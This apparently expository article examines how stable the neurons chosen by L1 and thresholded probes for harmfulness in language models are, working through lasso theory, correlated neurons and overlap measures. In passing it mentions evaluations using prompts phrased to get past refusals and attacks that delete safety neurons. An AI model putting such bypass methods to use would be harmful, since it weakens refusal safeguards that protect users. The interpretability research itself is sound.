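# How stable are the neurons that sparse probes select as encoding harmfulness?

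## What does a sparse probe for harmfulness do, and what is claimed for the neurons it selects?

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and similar harms. To refuse selectively, a model has to represent somewhere in its internal computations that a request is harmful. Interpretability researchers, who study these computations, try to find where. One way is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a prompt is harmful. A sparse probe uses only a few of those numbers. Researchers often call the units that produce them "safety neurons", or the neurons that encode harmfulness.

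Some methods then rely on the specific neurons selected. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the neurons that a probe picks out and freezes the rest of the model. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) holds a selected set at fixed values to trigger refusals. If a second fit on similar data would have selected different neurons, it is less clear what the neurons used by these methods encode.

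### Neurons, activations and pooling

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector for each token, the residual stream. In most recent models the feed-forward part is gated. For a token with vector $x$ it computes

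$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad h = W_{\text{down}}\,z .$$

Here $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are learned matrices that map $x$ to a longer vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate $z_j$ is one neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation on that token. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the activations into the layer's output $h$. Each neuron adds its own column of $W_{\text{down}}$, a fixed direction, to the output in proportion to its activation.

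Studies differ in what they count as a neuron. Behrouzi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues treat the outputs of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ as separate neurons, so one neuron in the sense above counts as two. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, also include coordinates of the residual stream, which is a bigger departure from that sense. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that a nonlinearity acts on each feed-forward neuron individually, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the residual stream.

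A neuron has one activation per token, but the label "harmful" applies to a whole prompt, so each neuron's activations must be reduced to one number per prompt. Suppose a neuron's activations over a five-token prompt are 0.1, 0.0, 2.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Taking the last token gives 0.3, the mean gives 0.6 and the maximum gives 2.4. Zhao and colleagues take the last token, because in these models each token's vector can include information from all earlier tokens. Jiao and colleagues take the mean. Behrouzi and colleagues take the maximum, arguing that harmful intent may show at only a few tokens and that averaging would dilute it. Any pooling loses some detail. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe on averaged activations cannot tell a neuron for French nouns from a neuron for French verbs.

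### The probe and its two penalties

The usual probe is logistic regression. Write $a$ for the pooled activations of $p$ neurons on one prompt. The probe gives each neuron a weight and outputs

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}} .$$

A positive weight means that higher activation raises the predicted probability of harm. To fit the weights on $n$ labelled prompts, with $y_i = +1$ for harmful and $-1$ for benign, a researcher minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights:

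$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot a_i + b)}\right) + \lambda R(w).$$

The L1 penalty is $R(w) = \sum_j |w_j|$, and the L2 penalty is $R(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. Papers usually report the penalty's strength as $C = 1/\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

Raising a weight from zero to a tiny value $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the L1 penalty but only a negligible $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2$ to the L2 penalty. L2 therefore gives some weight to almost every neuron that is at all useful, while L1 leaves a neuron's weight at exactly zero unless raising it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ per unit of weight.

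A made-up example with five neurons and eight prompts can be solved by hand. The table gives the activations on the four harmful prompts, relative to each neuron's average. The four benign prompts have the same activations with every sign reversed. The penalty is $\lambda = 0.8$, or $C = 1.25$. "Pull" is the rate at which the error would fall if the neuron's weight rose, measured at the L1 solution.

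| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Pull | L1 weight | L2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 fit keeps neurons 1 and 2. It drops neurons 4 and 5 because they carry no information about the label. Neuron 3 does carry information, and the L2 fit gives it a substantial weight. The L1 fit drops it because, with neurons 1 and 2 already included, moving its weight away from zero would reduce the loss at an initial rate of 0.64 per unit, less than the L1 penalty of 0.8 per unit. A neuron with zero weight can therefore still be related to harm.

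The number of neurons L1 keeps depends on both $C$ and $n$, so a description of the selected neurons is incomplete without both values. In the example, any $C$ of 0.5 or less leaves none. The number of prompts matters because the error is a sum over prompts while the penalty is not. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses L1 to select neurons in BERT, an older language model, that separate machine-written from human text. With $C = 0.005$, the fit keeps no neurons for any of six text generators when it uses 500 texts, but keeps some for all six when it uses 7,500.

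Many papers judge a probe's predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. In the example, the L1 probe scores the harmful prompts 1.39, 1.39, 0 and 0, and the benign ones −1.39, −1.39, 0 and 0. Of the 16 harmful–benign pairs, 12 are in the right order and 4 are ties, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues rank individual neurons by AUROC, using each neuron's activation as the score.

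### From k-sparse probing to H-Neurons

Gurnee and colleagues gave sparse probing of language models its standard form in 2023. Their k-sparse probe uses at most $k$ neurons. Checking every subset is infeasible for all but small problems, so most methods score the neurons, keep the top $k$ and refit the probe on those alone. They list scoring rules from earlier work, including the difference between a neuron's average activations in the two classes and the size of its weight in an L1-penalised probe. They added a procedure that finds the provably best subset when $k$ is small, and another that reduces $k$ step by step, refitting each time. They probed seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is French or Python code, but did not include harmfulness.

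They cautioned that probing "offers limited insight into causation" and that a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant with the ones it keeps. They also tested the effect of ablating some neurons. Fixing a single French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left its error on other text nearly unchanged. In the largest model, the same kind of ablation raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

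The best-known recent use of an L1 probe to select neurons is in the study of hallucination, the confident production of false statements. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) asked six models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 cases in which all ten answers were right and 1,000 in which all ten were wrong. GPT-4o marked the tokens in each response that stated the answer.

They did not feed raw activations to the probe. A neuron can be very active and still hardly affect the layer's output, if its column in $W_{\text{down}}$ is short. So they computed a contribution score for neuron $j$ at each token,

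$$\frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h^{(j)}$ is the part of the layer's output that comes from neuron $j$ alone. A neuron with activation 2 and an output column of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1; if the whole output has length 20, the score is 0.05. They averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive examples. True answers and all the surrounding words were negatives, which should keep out neurons that respond to answering in general.

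Gao and colleagues then fit the L1 probe over all neurons at once. They chose the $C$ that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. The number of neurons selected therefore depends on the effect of suppressing them as well as on how well they predict. The H-Neurons are defined in one place as the neurons with non-zero weights and in another as only those with positive weights. These sets differ whenever the fit produces a negative weight. The interventions use the neurons with positive weights.

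The resulting sets contain between 0.01 and 0.35 neurons per thousand. On new trivia questions, probes on these neurons identified hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56% to 68%. But on questions about invented entities, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons scored 43%, below the 51% for random neurons. Random neurons also beat guessing on the trivia questions, which suggests that information about hallucination is spread widely through the models.

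Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured, among other things, how often the models gave harmful answers to 390 forbidden questions posed in forms meant to get past refusals. Harmful compliance generally rose with the factor, though in some models it dipped at intermediate values. They interpret this, together with similar results for false premises, misleading context and user pushback, as evidence that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to give users what they ask for. The probe was trained without labels for harm, so the experiment gives evidence about compliance with harmful requests but little about whether these neurons detect them.

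### What the label "harmful" stands for

A probe for harmfulness needs labelled prompts, and the label usually records which dataset a prompt came from. Behrouzi and colleagues take their harmful prompts from three collections of dangerous questions (CatHarmfulQA, HarmfulQA and a set from the LLM-LAT project) and their benign ones from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning problems. Zhao and colleagues use 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 200 everyday instructions from Alpaca. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) also uses Alpaca as its safe baseline, comparing ten prompts for each of 55 kinds of harm with ten Alpaca prompts.

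Such sets differ in topic, phrasing and length as well as in harm, and a probe can use any of these differences to separate the classes. Some studies draw both classes from the same source. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts from WildGuardMix and groups near-duplicates together before splitting the prompts into training and test sets. Jiao and colleagues pool seven safety benchmarks, about 237,000 examples, and reduce their categories of harm to a single yes-or-no label. The examples include model responses as well as user prompts, so "harmful" covers both requests for dangerous content and responses that contain it.

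### Detection, localisation and causation

A sparse probe that fits well can be used to make three different claims about the neurons it selects. The detection claim is that they predict the label, and this is the only one of the three that follows from a high AUROC. The localisation claim is that these neurons in particular carry the information, so repeating the search should select them again. The causal claim is that changing them changes what the model does.

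The five-neuron example shows that a probe can detect harm well without establishing which neurons encode it. Neuron 3 alone puts the eight prompts in the same order as neurons 1 and 2 together, so both probes have an AUROC of 0.875 even though they share no neurons. If neuron 3's activations on the first two prompts had been 1.1 instead of 0.8, the L1 fit would have kept it and dropped the other two, and the AUROC alone would not have revealed the switch.

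Jiao and colleagues widened the range of penalty strengths they searched, and the performance of their finished detector changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. They take this as a sign of stability, but it is a sign only that detection is stable. They did not compare the selected coordinates, and a second classifier that uses those coordinates can make up for changes in the selection. In another experiment, they varied how many coordinates to keep in Llama-3.2-1B. Going from 571 to 4,214 raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, only from 84.0 to 85.8. Since sets of such different sizes perform similarly, good performance does little to show which coordinates belong in the set.

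Testing localisation requires comparing the sets themselves. The common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two fits each select ten neurons and share six, they select fourteen distinct neurons in total, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Two sets of equal size must share about 82% of their members to reach 0.7. Differences in set size also lower the overlap: if the 571 coordinates above all lie within the 4,214, it is still only 0.14. The study of AI-text detection in BERT records an overlap of 1.0 where every fit returned an empty set, even though no neurons were selected.

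Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance, which is close to zero for small sets. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of ten would share 0.0003 neurons on average. An overlap of 0.43 in that model is far above chance but also far from a complete match. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined H-Neurons in the same model with these distinctions in mind, and found support for detection and a modest causal effect but not for unique localisation.

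### Most harmfulness studies select neurons differently

L1 selection is uncommon in work on harmfulness. Jiao and colleagues use it with a weak penalty ($C$ between 100 and 1,000), then keep only the largest weights, enough to make up a set share (60% to 90%) of the total. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a penalty that is nine parts L1 to one part L2, but its inputs are features learned by a separate network, not neurons.

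Thresholded probes are more common. They give every neuron a weight and keep those whose weights stand out. Behrouzi and colleagues fit one probe per layer and projection, standardise the weights, and keep neurons whose positive weight is more than two, three or four standard deviations above the average. *Mask2Shield* (2026), a defence against attacks that delete safety neurons, selects neurons similarly. Such a cut-off is relative to the layer, so it tends to return some neurons even where the probe predicts badly, whereas a strong L1 penalty can return none.

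Zhao and colleagues object that the weights of such a probe "are not identifiable" when neurons far outnumber prompts. If there are more neurons than training prompts, the weights can be shifted in some directions without changing the prediction for any training prompt. An L2 penalty still gives a single solution, but the data alone do not determine it. Zhao and colleagues instead test each neuron separately for a higher average activation on harmful prompts, correct for the number of tests, discard neurons that are also active on ordinary exam questions, and keep the top 1,000 or 2,500 by AUROC. *SEAL* (2026) uses a simpler method, keeping neurons for which the gap between average activations on harmful and benign prompts is more than two standard deviations above the typical gap, about 3% of the total. Other work selects no neurons. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026),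 for instance, fits an L2-penalised probe to the whole residual stream at the last prompt token, which can support a claim about detection but not about particular units.

No published study appears to have refitted an L1 probe for harmfulness and checked whether it selected the same neurons. The direct evidence on how stable L1 selection is comes from probes for other properties, mainly hallucination and machine-written text. The evidence on harmfulness comes mostly from thresholded probes and tests of individual neurons.

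## Why can an L1 penalty choose different neurons from nearly the same data?

When several neurons carry nearly the same information about harm, an L1 fit often keeps only one of them, and small differences in the sample can change which one.

### When a neuron enters the fit

Write $t_i = 1$ for a harmful prompt and $t_i = 0$ for a benign one, and let $P_i$ be the probe's predicted probability of harm. The residual $r_i = t_i - P_i$ is the error that remains on prompt $i$. The "pull" on neuron $j$ in the five-neuron example is then

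$$g_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, r_i ,$$

which, up to scaling, is the correlation between the neuron's activations and the residual. A set of weights minimises the L1 objective exactly when every neuron satisfies

$$g_j = \lambda\,\text{sign}(w_j) \ \text{ if } w_j \neq 0, \qquad |g_j| \le \lambda \ \text{ if } w_j = 0 .$$

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) derives these conditions for linear regression and for a wider class of losses that includes logistic loss. They require every neuron in the probe to have a pull of size exactly $\lambda$, and no neuron outside the probe to have a larger one.

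In the five-neuron example, when the penalty $\lambda$ is huge, every prediction is 0.5, neurons 1 and 2 each have a pull of 2, and neuron 3 has a pull of 1.6. Once $\lambda$ drops below 2, neurons 1 and 2 enter the probe. Their weights grow as $\lambda$ falls further, which shrinks the residual and so reduces neuron 3's pull too. That pull stays at 80% of $\lambda$ however far $\lambda$ falls, so neuron 3 never enters.

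Now suppose that neuron $j$ is in the probe with a positive weight, and that neuron $k$ is a near-duplicate whose activations are $a_{ik} = a_{ij} + d_i$, with every $d_i$ small. Its pull is

$$g_k = \lambda + \sum_i d_i\, r_i .$$

A near-duplicate of a selected neuron is therefore always close to the threshold. If the small differences $d_i$ happen to correlate negatively with the residual, neuron $k$ keeps a weight of zero. If they correlate positively, the current weights are not optimal, and neuron $k$ has to join neuron $j$ in the probe or replace it.

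### Two neurons with the same signal

Squared error makes the arithmetic easier than logistic loss, and the mechanism is the same. Statisticians call L1-penalised linear regression the lasso. Take labels of $+1$ and $-1$, scale each neuron to mean 0 and variance 1, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot a_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| .$$

Two neurons each equal a common harm signal plus their own independent noise. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their correlations with the label in the sample, with $c_1 > c_2$, and let $\rho$ be their correlation with each other. Neuron 1 enters when $\lambda$ reaches $c_1$. While it is alone its weight is $c_1 - \lambda$, and the pull on neuron 2, averaged over prompts, is $c_2 - \rho(c_1 - \lambda)$. Neuron 2 stays out while this is less than $\lambda$, which rearranges to

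$$c_1 - c_2 > (1-\rho)(c_1 - \lambda).$$

The left side is neuron 1's lead over neuron 2, and the right side is the smallest lead that excludes neuron 2. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a lead of 0.006 is enough. The table shows one sample in which only neuron 1 is selected and another in which only neuron 2 is.

| | Neuron 1's correlation with label | Neuron 2's correlation with label | L1 fit keeps | Its weight | Pull on the other neuron |
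|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.62 | 0.60 | Neuron 1 | 0.12 | 0.486 |
| Sample B | 0.60 | 0.62 | Neuron 2 | 0.12 | 0.486 |

The two probes share no neurons, yet their scores correlate at 0.95 and they predict the label equally well.

Sampling error often produces leads of this size. If both neurons have a true correlation of 0.61 with the label, the gap between their sample correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.018 at 200 prompts, three times the lead needed for the penalty to drop one of them. About three in four fits would then keep only one neuron, with either equally likely to be kept. With 20,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.0018, and nearly every fit would keep both. The choice is therefore arbitrary because there are too few prompts to tell the two neurons apart. More similar neurons require more prompts, because as $\rho$ approaches 1, the lead needed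 shrinks in proportion to $1-\rho$, while the typical lead shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

Many papers had noted that the lasso tends to keep one variable from a correlated group. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) give what they believe is the first precise statement of this with a proof. Their model has a hidden variable, two noisy copies of it, and a third variable that is slightly less important but directly observed. As the sample grows and the noise in the copies shrinks at a set rate, the first two variables the lasso selects are the third variable and one of the copies, and each copy is chosen with probability approaching one half. The setting is narrow; for example, the hidden variable must be only slightly more important than the third variable, or the lasso could select the second copy earlier.

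The weaker third variable appears in nearly every fit, while each copy of the stronger one appears in only about half, so ranking variables by how often repeated fits select them puts the weaker one first. Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 observations of 100 variables, ten of which were copies of one strong hidden signal. In the simulated dataset they plot, many of the weak variables were selected more often than the copies. A neuron can therefore have a low selection frequency because it has many substitutes.

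### Larger clusters

Suppose that harm-related activations fall into many clusters of $m$ interchangeable neurons, and that each fit keeps one neuron per cluster at random. Two independent fits agree on a given cluster's representative with probability $1/m$. With $k$ clusters they share about $k/m$ neurons, out of $2k - k/m$ distinct neurons in total, so the Jaccard overlap is about

$$\frac{k/m}{2k - k/m} = \frac{1}{2m-1}.$$

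The overlap is 0.33 for pairs, 0.20 for triples and 0.05 for clusters of ten, even though both fits have found every cluster.

Real clusters will depart from these figures. If one neuron in a pair is slightly better and is selected 80% of the time, two fits choose the same neuron with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the overlap rises to about 0.52. Overlap is also higher between two bootstrap resamples of one dataset, because both tend to favor whichever neuron happened to do better in that dataset. When the two neurons are equally good, fits to two resamples choose the same one about two-thirds of the time, which gives an overlap of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for two fresh datasets. Bootstrap tests can therefore overstate how stable a selection would be on new data.

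Language models may contain such clusters. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 neurons that L1 probes for hallucination selected in Gemma 3 4B, across three question sets. For 19 of them, at least one unselected neuron had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. The strongest such correlation for each of the 22 ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. They don't report the same figures for randomly chosen neurons, so correlations this strong may be common throughout the model. If the correlation in the worked example were 0.7 instead of 0.95, with everything else the same, roughly two fits in three would keep both neurons. Arbitrary selection is most likely for the neurons whose strongest correlation is near 0.97.

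In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". Ablating all six changes the model's predictions greatly, but ablating any one does almost nothing, so they describe the group as "redundant voting". They identified the group by its influence on predictions, without measuring whether the neurons' activations correlate, and the behaviour is grammatical. But if neurons that detect harm work similarly, a probe fitted to all layers at once would have several near-substitutes to choose from, some in different layers.

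### When L1 selects a neuron outside the true set

In the examples so far, every candidate was a good one. L1 can also select a neuron that adds nothing to the others, and more data will not always correct this. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when it happens. Suppose that the label really depends on a small set $S$ of variables, with weights $w_S$. Let $C_{SS}$ be the matrix of correlations among them, and let $C_{jS}$ be the row of correlations between an outside variable $j$ and each member of $S$. Their "irrepresentable condition" is that, for every $j$ outside $S$,

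$$\left| C_{jS}\, C_{SS}^{-1}\, \text{sign}(w_S) \right| < 1 .$$

The product $C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients that best reconstruct variable $j$ from the variables in $S$. The condition requires that no variable outside $S$ be too easy to reconstruct from those in $S$, once each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true weight. With a fixed number of variables, a slightly stricter version (the left side must stay below 1 by a fixed margin) guarantees that the lasso finds the true set as data accumulate. If the version above fails, no choice of penalty makes the lasso find that set reliably.

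In the five-neuron example, neuron 3's activations are exactly 0.4 times neuron 1's plus 0.4 times neuron 2's. A weight of 1 on neuron 3 therefore has the same effect as weights of 0.4 on each of the other two, which total only 0.8, so the L1 penalty favors neurons 1 and 2. If neuron 3's activations were 1.1 instead of 0.8, matching a weight of 1 on neuron 3 would take weights of 0.55 on each of the other two, for a total of 1.1, and neuron 3 would be selected instead.

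Zhao and Yu give a similar example with 1,000 observations, two relevant variables, and an irrelevant third variable equal to two-thirds of each relevant one plus some noise. When both true weights are positive, the two-thirds coefficients sum to 4/3, and the lasso selects the irrelevant variable first and never drops it. When one true weight is negative, the two-thirds coefficients cancel, and a suitable penalty recovers the true pair. In a harmfulness probe, a neuron that responds to sensitive topics in general could similarly displace a violence neuron and a fraud neuron if its activation were roughly a blend of theirs.

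The condition is hard to satisfy with many correlated variables. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how often it held. With 8 variables, one of them relevant, it always held. With 256 variables, it held 19.5% of the time when 32 were relevant and never when 64 were. The condition is guaranteed to hold if every correlation is below $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant variables. For ten relevant neurons, that limit is 0.053, far below the correlations that Cavus and colleagues measured. Exceeding the limit does not prove that the condition fails, but nobody can check the condition directly for a language model, because that requires knowing which neurons are truly relevant.

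A true set of neurons also may not exist. The theorem assumes that the label depends on only a few of the measured variables. If many neurons carry noisy copies of one harm signal, the best linear probe gives weight to all of them, and L1 has no small correct set to find. Zhao and Yu's proofs are also for linear regression, whereas most probes use logistic loss.

### The elastic net's grouping effect

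Adding some L2 penalty makes correlated neurons more likely to enter together. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed the combination

$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2 .$$

The argument is simplest for two identical neurons. Under a pure L1 penalty, splitting a total weight of 1 as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) costs the same. The squared term costs 1 for the first two and only 0.5 for the even split, so any L2 penalty at all makes the even split the single best answer. For neurons that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie prove that

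$$\frac{|w_j - w_k|}{\sum_i |y_i|} \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2} .$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two weights must become equal. The proof assumes that both neurons already have non-zero weights of the same sign, so the bound does not guarantee that a near-duplicate gets a non-zero weight. The bound also loosens quickly as the correlation falls. Cavus and colleagues found correlations from 0.61 to 0.97, and the bound is almost four times larger at 0.61 than at 0.97.

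Adding an L2 penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$ to the L1 penalty gives an elastic net. In sample A above, with the error still averaged over prompts, this brings in neuron 2 only if $\lambda_2$ is above 0.14. At $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ the fit keeps both neurons in both samples, but their weights, 0.063 and 0.027 in sample A, swap in sample B, so their ranking still reverses. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* uses nine parts L1 to one part L2, which gives $\lambda_2 = 0.056$ here and still drops neuron 2. A study that uses an elastic net has therefore not necessarily dealt with correlated neurons.

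### More neurons than prompts

Harmfulness probes usually have far more neurons ($p$) than prompts ($n$). Zhao and colleagues, for example, search 1,060,864 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B with 400 labelled prompts.

Tibshirani shows that when the number of neurons $p$ exceeds the number of prompts $n$, an L1-penalized fit typically has a single solution with at most $n$ non-zero weights, including under the logistic loss. An L1 fit to those 400 prompts could therefore select at most about 400 neurons. If 2,000 neurons carried information about harm, the fit would have to leave out most of them, however informative they were.

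Zhao and colleagues object that the weights of a probe with no penalty are not identifiable. In their setting, there are at least 1,060,464 independent directions $v$ in weight space for which $a_i \cdot v = 0$ on every training prompt. Tibshirani points out that some variable will then have a positive weight in one best-fitting solution and a negative weight in another, which makes the individual weights impossible to interpret. Zhao and Yu recommend thresholding unpenalised weights to select variables consistently when $p$ is small, but note that this method no longer applies when $p$ exceeds $n$, because those weights are not well defined.

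Which solution a researcher gets then depends on the algorithm. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, changes them by a weighted sum of the training prompts' activation vectors. It never moves them along a direction $v$ that leaves every prediction unchanged, so the part of the starting weights that lies along $v$ stays the same. Suppose two neurons have identical activations on every training prompt, and the error is lowest when their weights sum to 2. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, gradient descent adds 0.9 to each, and they end at 1.2 and 0.8. If they start at −0.2 and 0.2, it adds 1 to each, and they end at 0.8 and 1.2. The starting weights alone determine which of the two neurons looks more important.

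For linear regression, *Direction Matters* (2020) describes this as a bias towards the best-fitting solution closest to the starting point. The same argument about the direction of the updates applies to a broad range of losses, according to *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018). Logistic loss without a penalty has no minimum if the probe can separate the classes perfectly, as it usually can when $p$ is much larger than $n$. The weights then keep growing, so the starting values matter less the longer training runs.

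Starting every weight at zero removes the dependence on a random start, and so does an L2 penalty if training runs long enough. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent on linear regression with a small L2 penalty ends near the solution with the smallest weights, wherever it starts. Either method makes the probe's weights reproducible on the same prompts, but a new set of prompts can still change which neurons have the largest weights.

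### What a random seed can change

Some studies repeat a probe with several random seeds to see whether the selected set changes. For an L1 probe on fixed data, the seed should make no difference. The L1 objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Tibshirani also shows that if the activations come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, for both logistic loss and squared error and for any $p$. Any two solvers that converge must then return the same neurons.

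Ties are possible when the inputs take only certain values or were processed after measurement. In an example with 5 observations and 10 variables, Tibshirani ran two algorithms with the same penalty, and one selected variables 1 to 4 while the other selected only 1 to 3. Even with ties, all solutions make the same predictions on the training data, and no variable has a positive coefficient in one and a negative one in another. Computers round activations when storing them, but exact ties across hundreds of prompts should be rare.

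Solvers that stop early are a more practical concern. Cavus and colleagues fitted their probes with liblinear, a solver available through the scikit-learn library. It considers variables in a random order that depends on the seed. The documentation for *LogisticRegression* warns that slightly different results on the same data are "not uncommon" and recommends a smaller tolerance, which makes the solver run longer. Near-duplicate neurons make this more likely to matter, because moving weight from one to the other barely changes the objective. In sample A, the best probe that uses only neuron 1 has an objective of 0.4928, and the best that uses only neuron 2 has 0.4950, less than half a percent higher. Refitting with a much smaller tolerance would show whether a difference between seeds comes from the solver.

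Most other uses of a seed change the data, such as which prompts go into the training set or which ones a bootstrap resample repeats. In studies of hallucination, a seed can also change the labels. Cavus and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. A question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time will pass that filter in only 60% of runs, so two runs train on different questions. Separate runs by Cavus and colleagues on NQ-Open, a set of web questions, gave AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.702. They attribute such differences to "run-to-run variation in $L_1$ selection", but an exact fit to fixed data does not vary, so the variation must come from the answers, the split or the solver. A harmfulness probe trained on a fixed list of labelled prompts avoids the variation that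 comes from sampling answers.

The choice of $C$ can also change which neurons are selected. Researchers often choose it by testing several values on held-out data, and a different split can lead to a different value. In sample A, any $\lambda$ between 0.22 and 0.62 keeps only neuron 1, and a smaller one keeps both neurons. With more neurons, weakening the penalty can also remove some, because a newly selected neuron takes over their role, so the neurons selected under a strong penalty may not all be selected under a weaker one.

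### Two meanings of "artifact"

If a second fit returns different neurons, calling the first set an artifact of the method can mean either that those neurons matched the labels only by chance, or that they carry a real signal but the choice of them over other neurons was arbitrary. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 is an artifact only in the second sense, because it carries the harm signal but neuron 2 would have done equally well.

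With so many neurons, some can match the harm labels by chance. Among a million independent neurons unrelated to harm, the best match to the labels of 400 prompts would have a correlation of about 0.25. A weak penalty can let such neurons into the probe. They would lose their correlation with harm on new prompts, whereas a neuron chosen arbitrarily from a cluster that does track harm would keep it. Good performance on held-out prompts is therefore evidence against chance matches, but not against an arbitrary choice within a cluster.

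Cavus and colleagues suggest that the selected neurons may be "cluster representatives" that point to a larger structure carrying information about hallucination. Faletto and Bien's theory supports treating such a choice as informative, because in their model a noisy copy of an important hidden variable can predict better than a weaker variable measured exactly. For harmfulness, the corresponding claim would be that each neuron L1 selects belongs to a group that tracks the harmfulness label. To support that claim, a researcher would have to show that when a new fit drops a neuron, it tends to select another with closely matching activations. If the replacements are unrelated to the neurons they replace, the cluster explanation fails, even if both fits predict well.

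## How much does the selected set change when the probe is fitted again?

Nobody appears to have measured how much the selected set changes when an L1 probe trained on harmfulness itself is fitted again. Jiao and colleagues come closest, but they fixed the random seed at 42 in all their experiments. They acknowledge "potential instability" in their layer-by-layer probes, but report only that the finished detector's scores are stable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, used the same kind of detector as a baseline for a system that stops harmful answers while the model is still writing them, but they compared only how well it detects harm.

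Three other studies refitted a probe and compared the selected sets. Cavus and colleagues used L1 probes for hallucination, Behrouzi and colleagues used thresholded probes for harmfulness, and *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* used L1 probes for machine-written text.

### Reading an overlap score

A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 sounds as if a new fit keeps less than half of the neurons, but it keeps more than that. If two sets of $k$ neurons share $s$ of them, they contain $2k - s$ distinct neurons, so $J = s/(2k - s)$. Solving for the share retained gives

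$$\frac{s}{k} = \frac{2J}{1+J} .$$

At $J = 0.47$, the shared fraction is 0.94/1.47, or about 64%. For sets of different sizes, the formula gives the number of shared neurons as a fraction of the average set size. If $J$ is an average of several overlaps, the formula slightly overstates the average share.

Two random sets of $k$ neurons out of $p$ share $k^2/p$ neurons on average, so their overlap is about $k/(2p)$ when $k$ is much smaller than $p$. This is 0.000014 for ten of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons and 0.004 for 74 of the 9,216 coordinates in the BERT study. Any method whose selections depend on the labels at all should easily exceed these figures.

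### H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B

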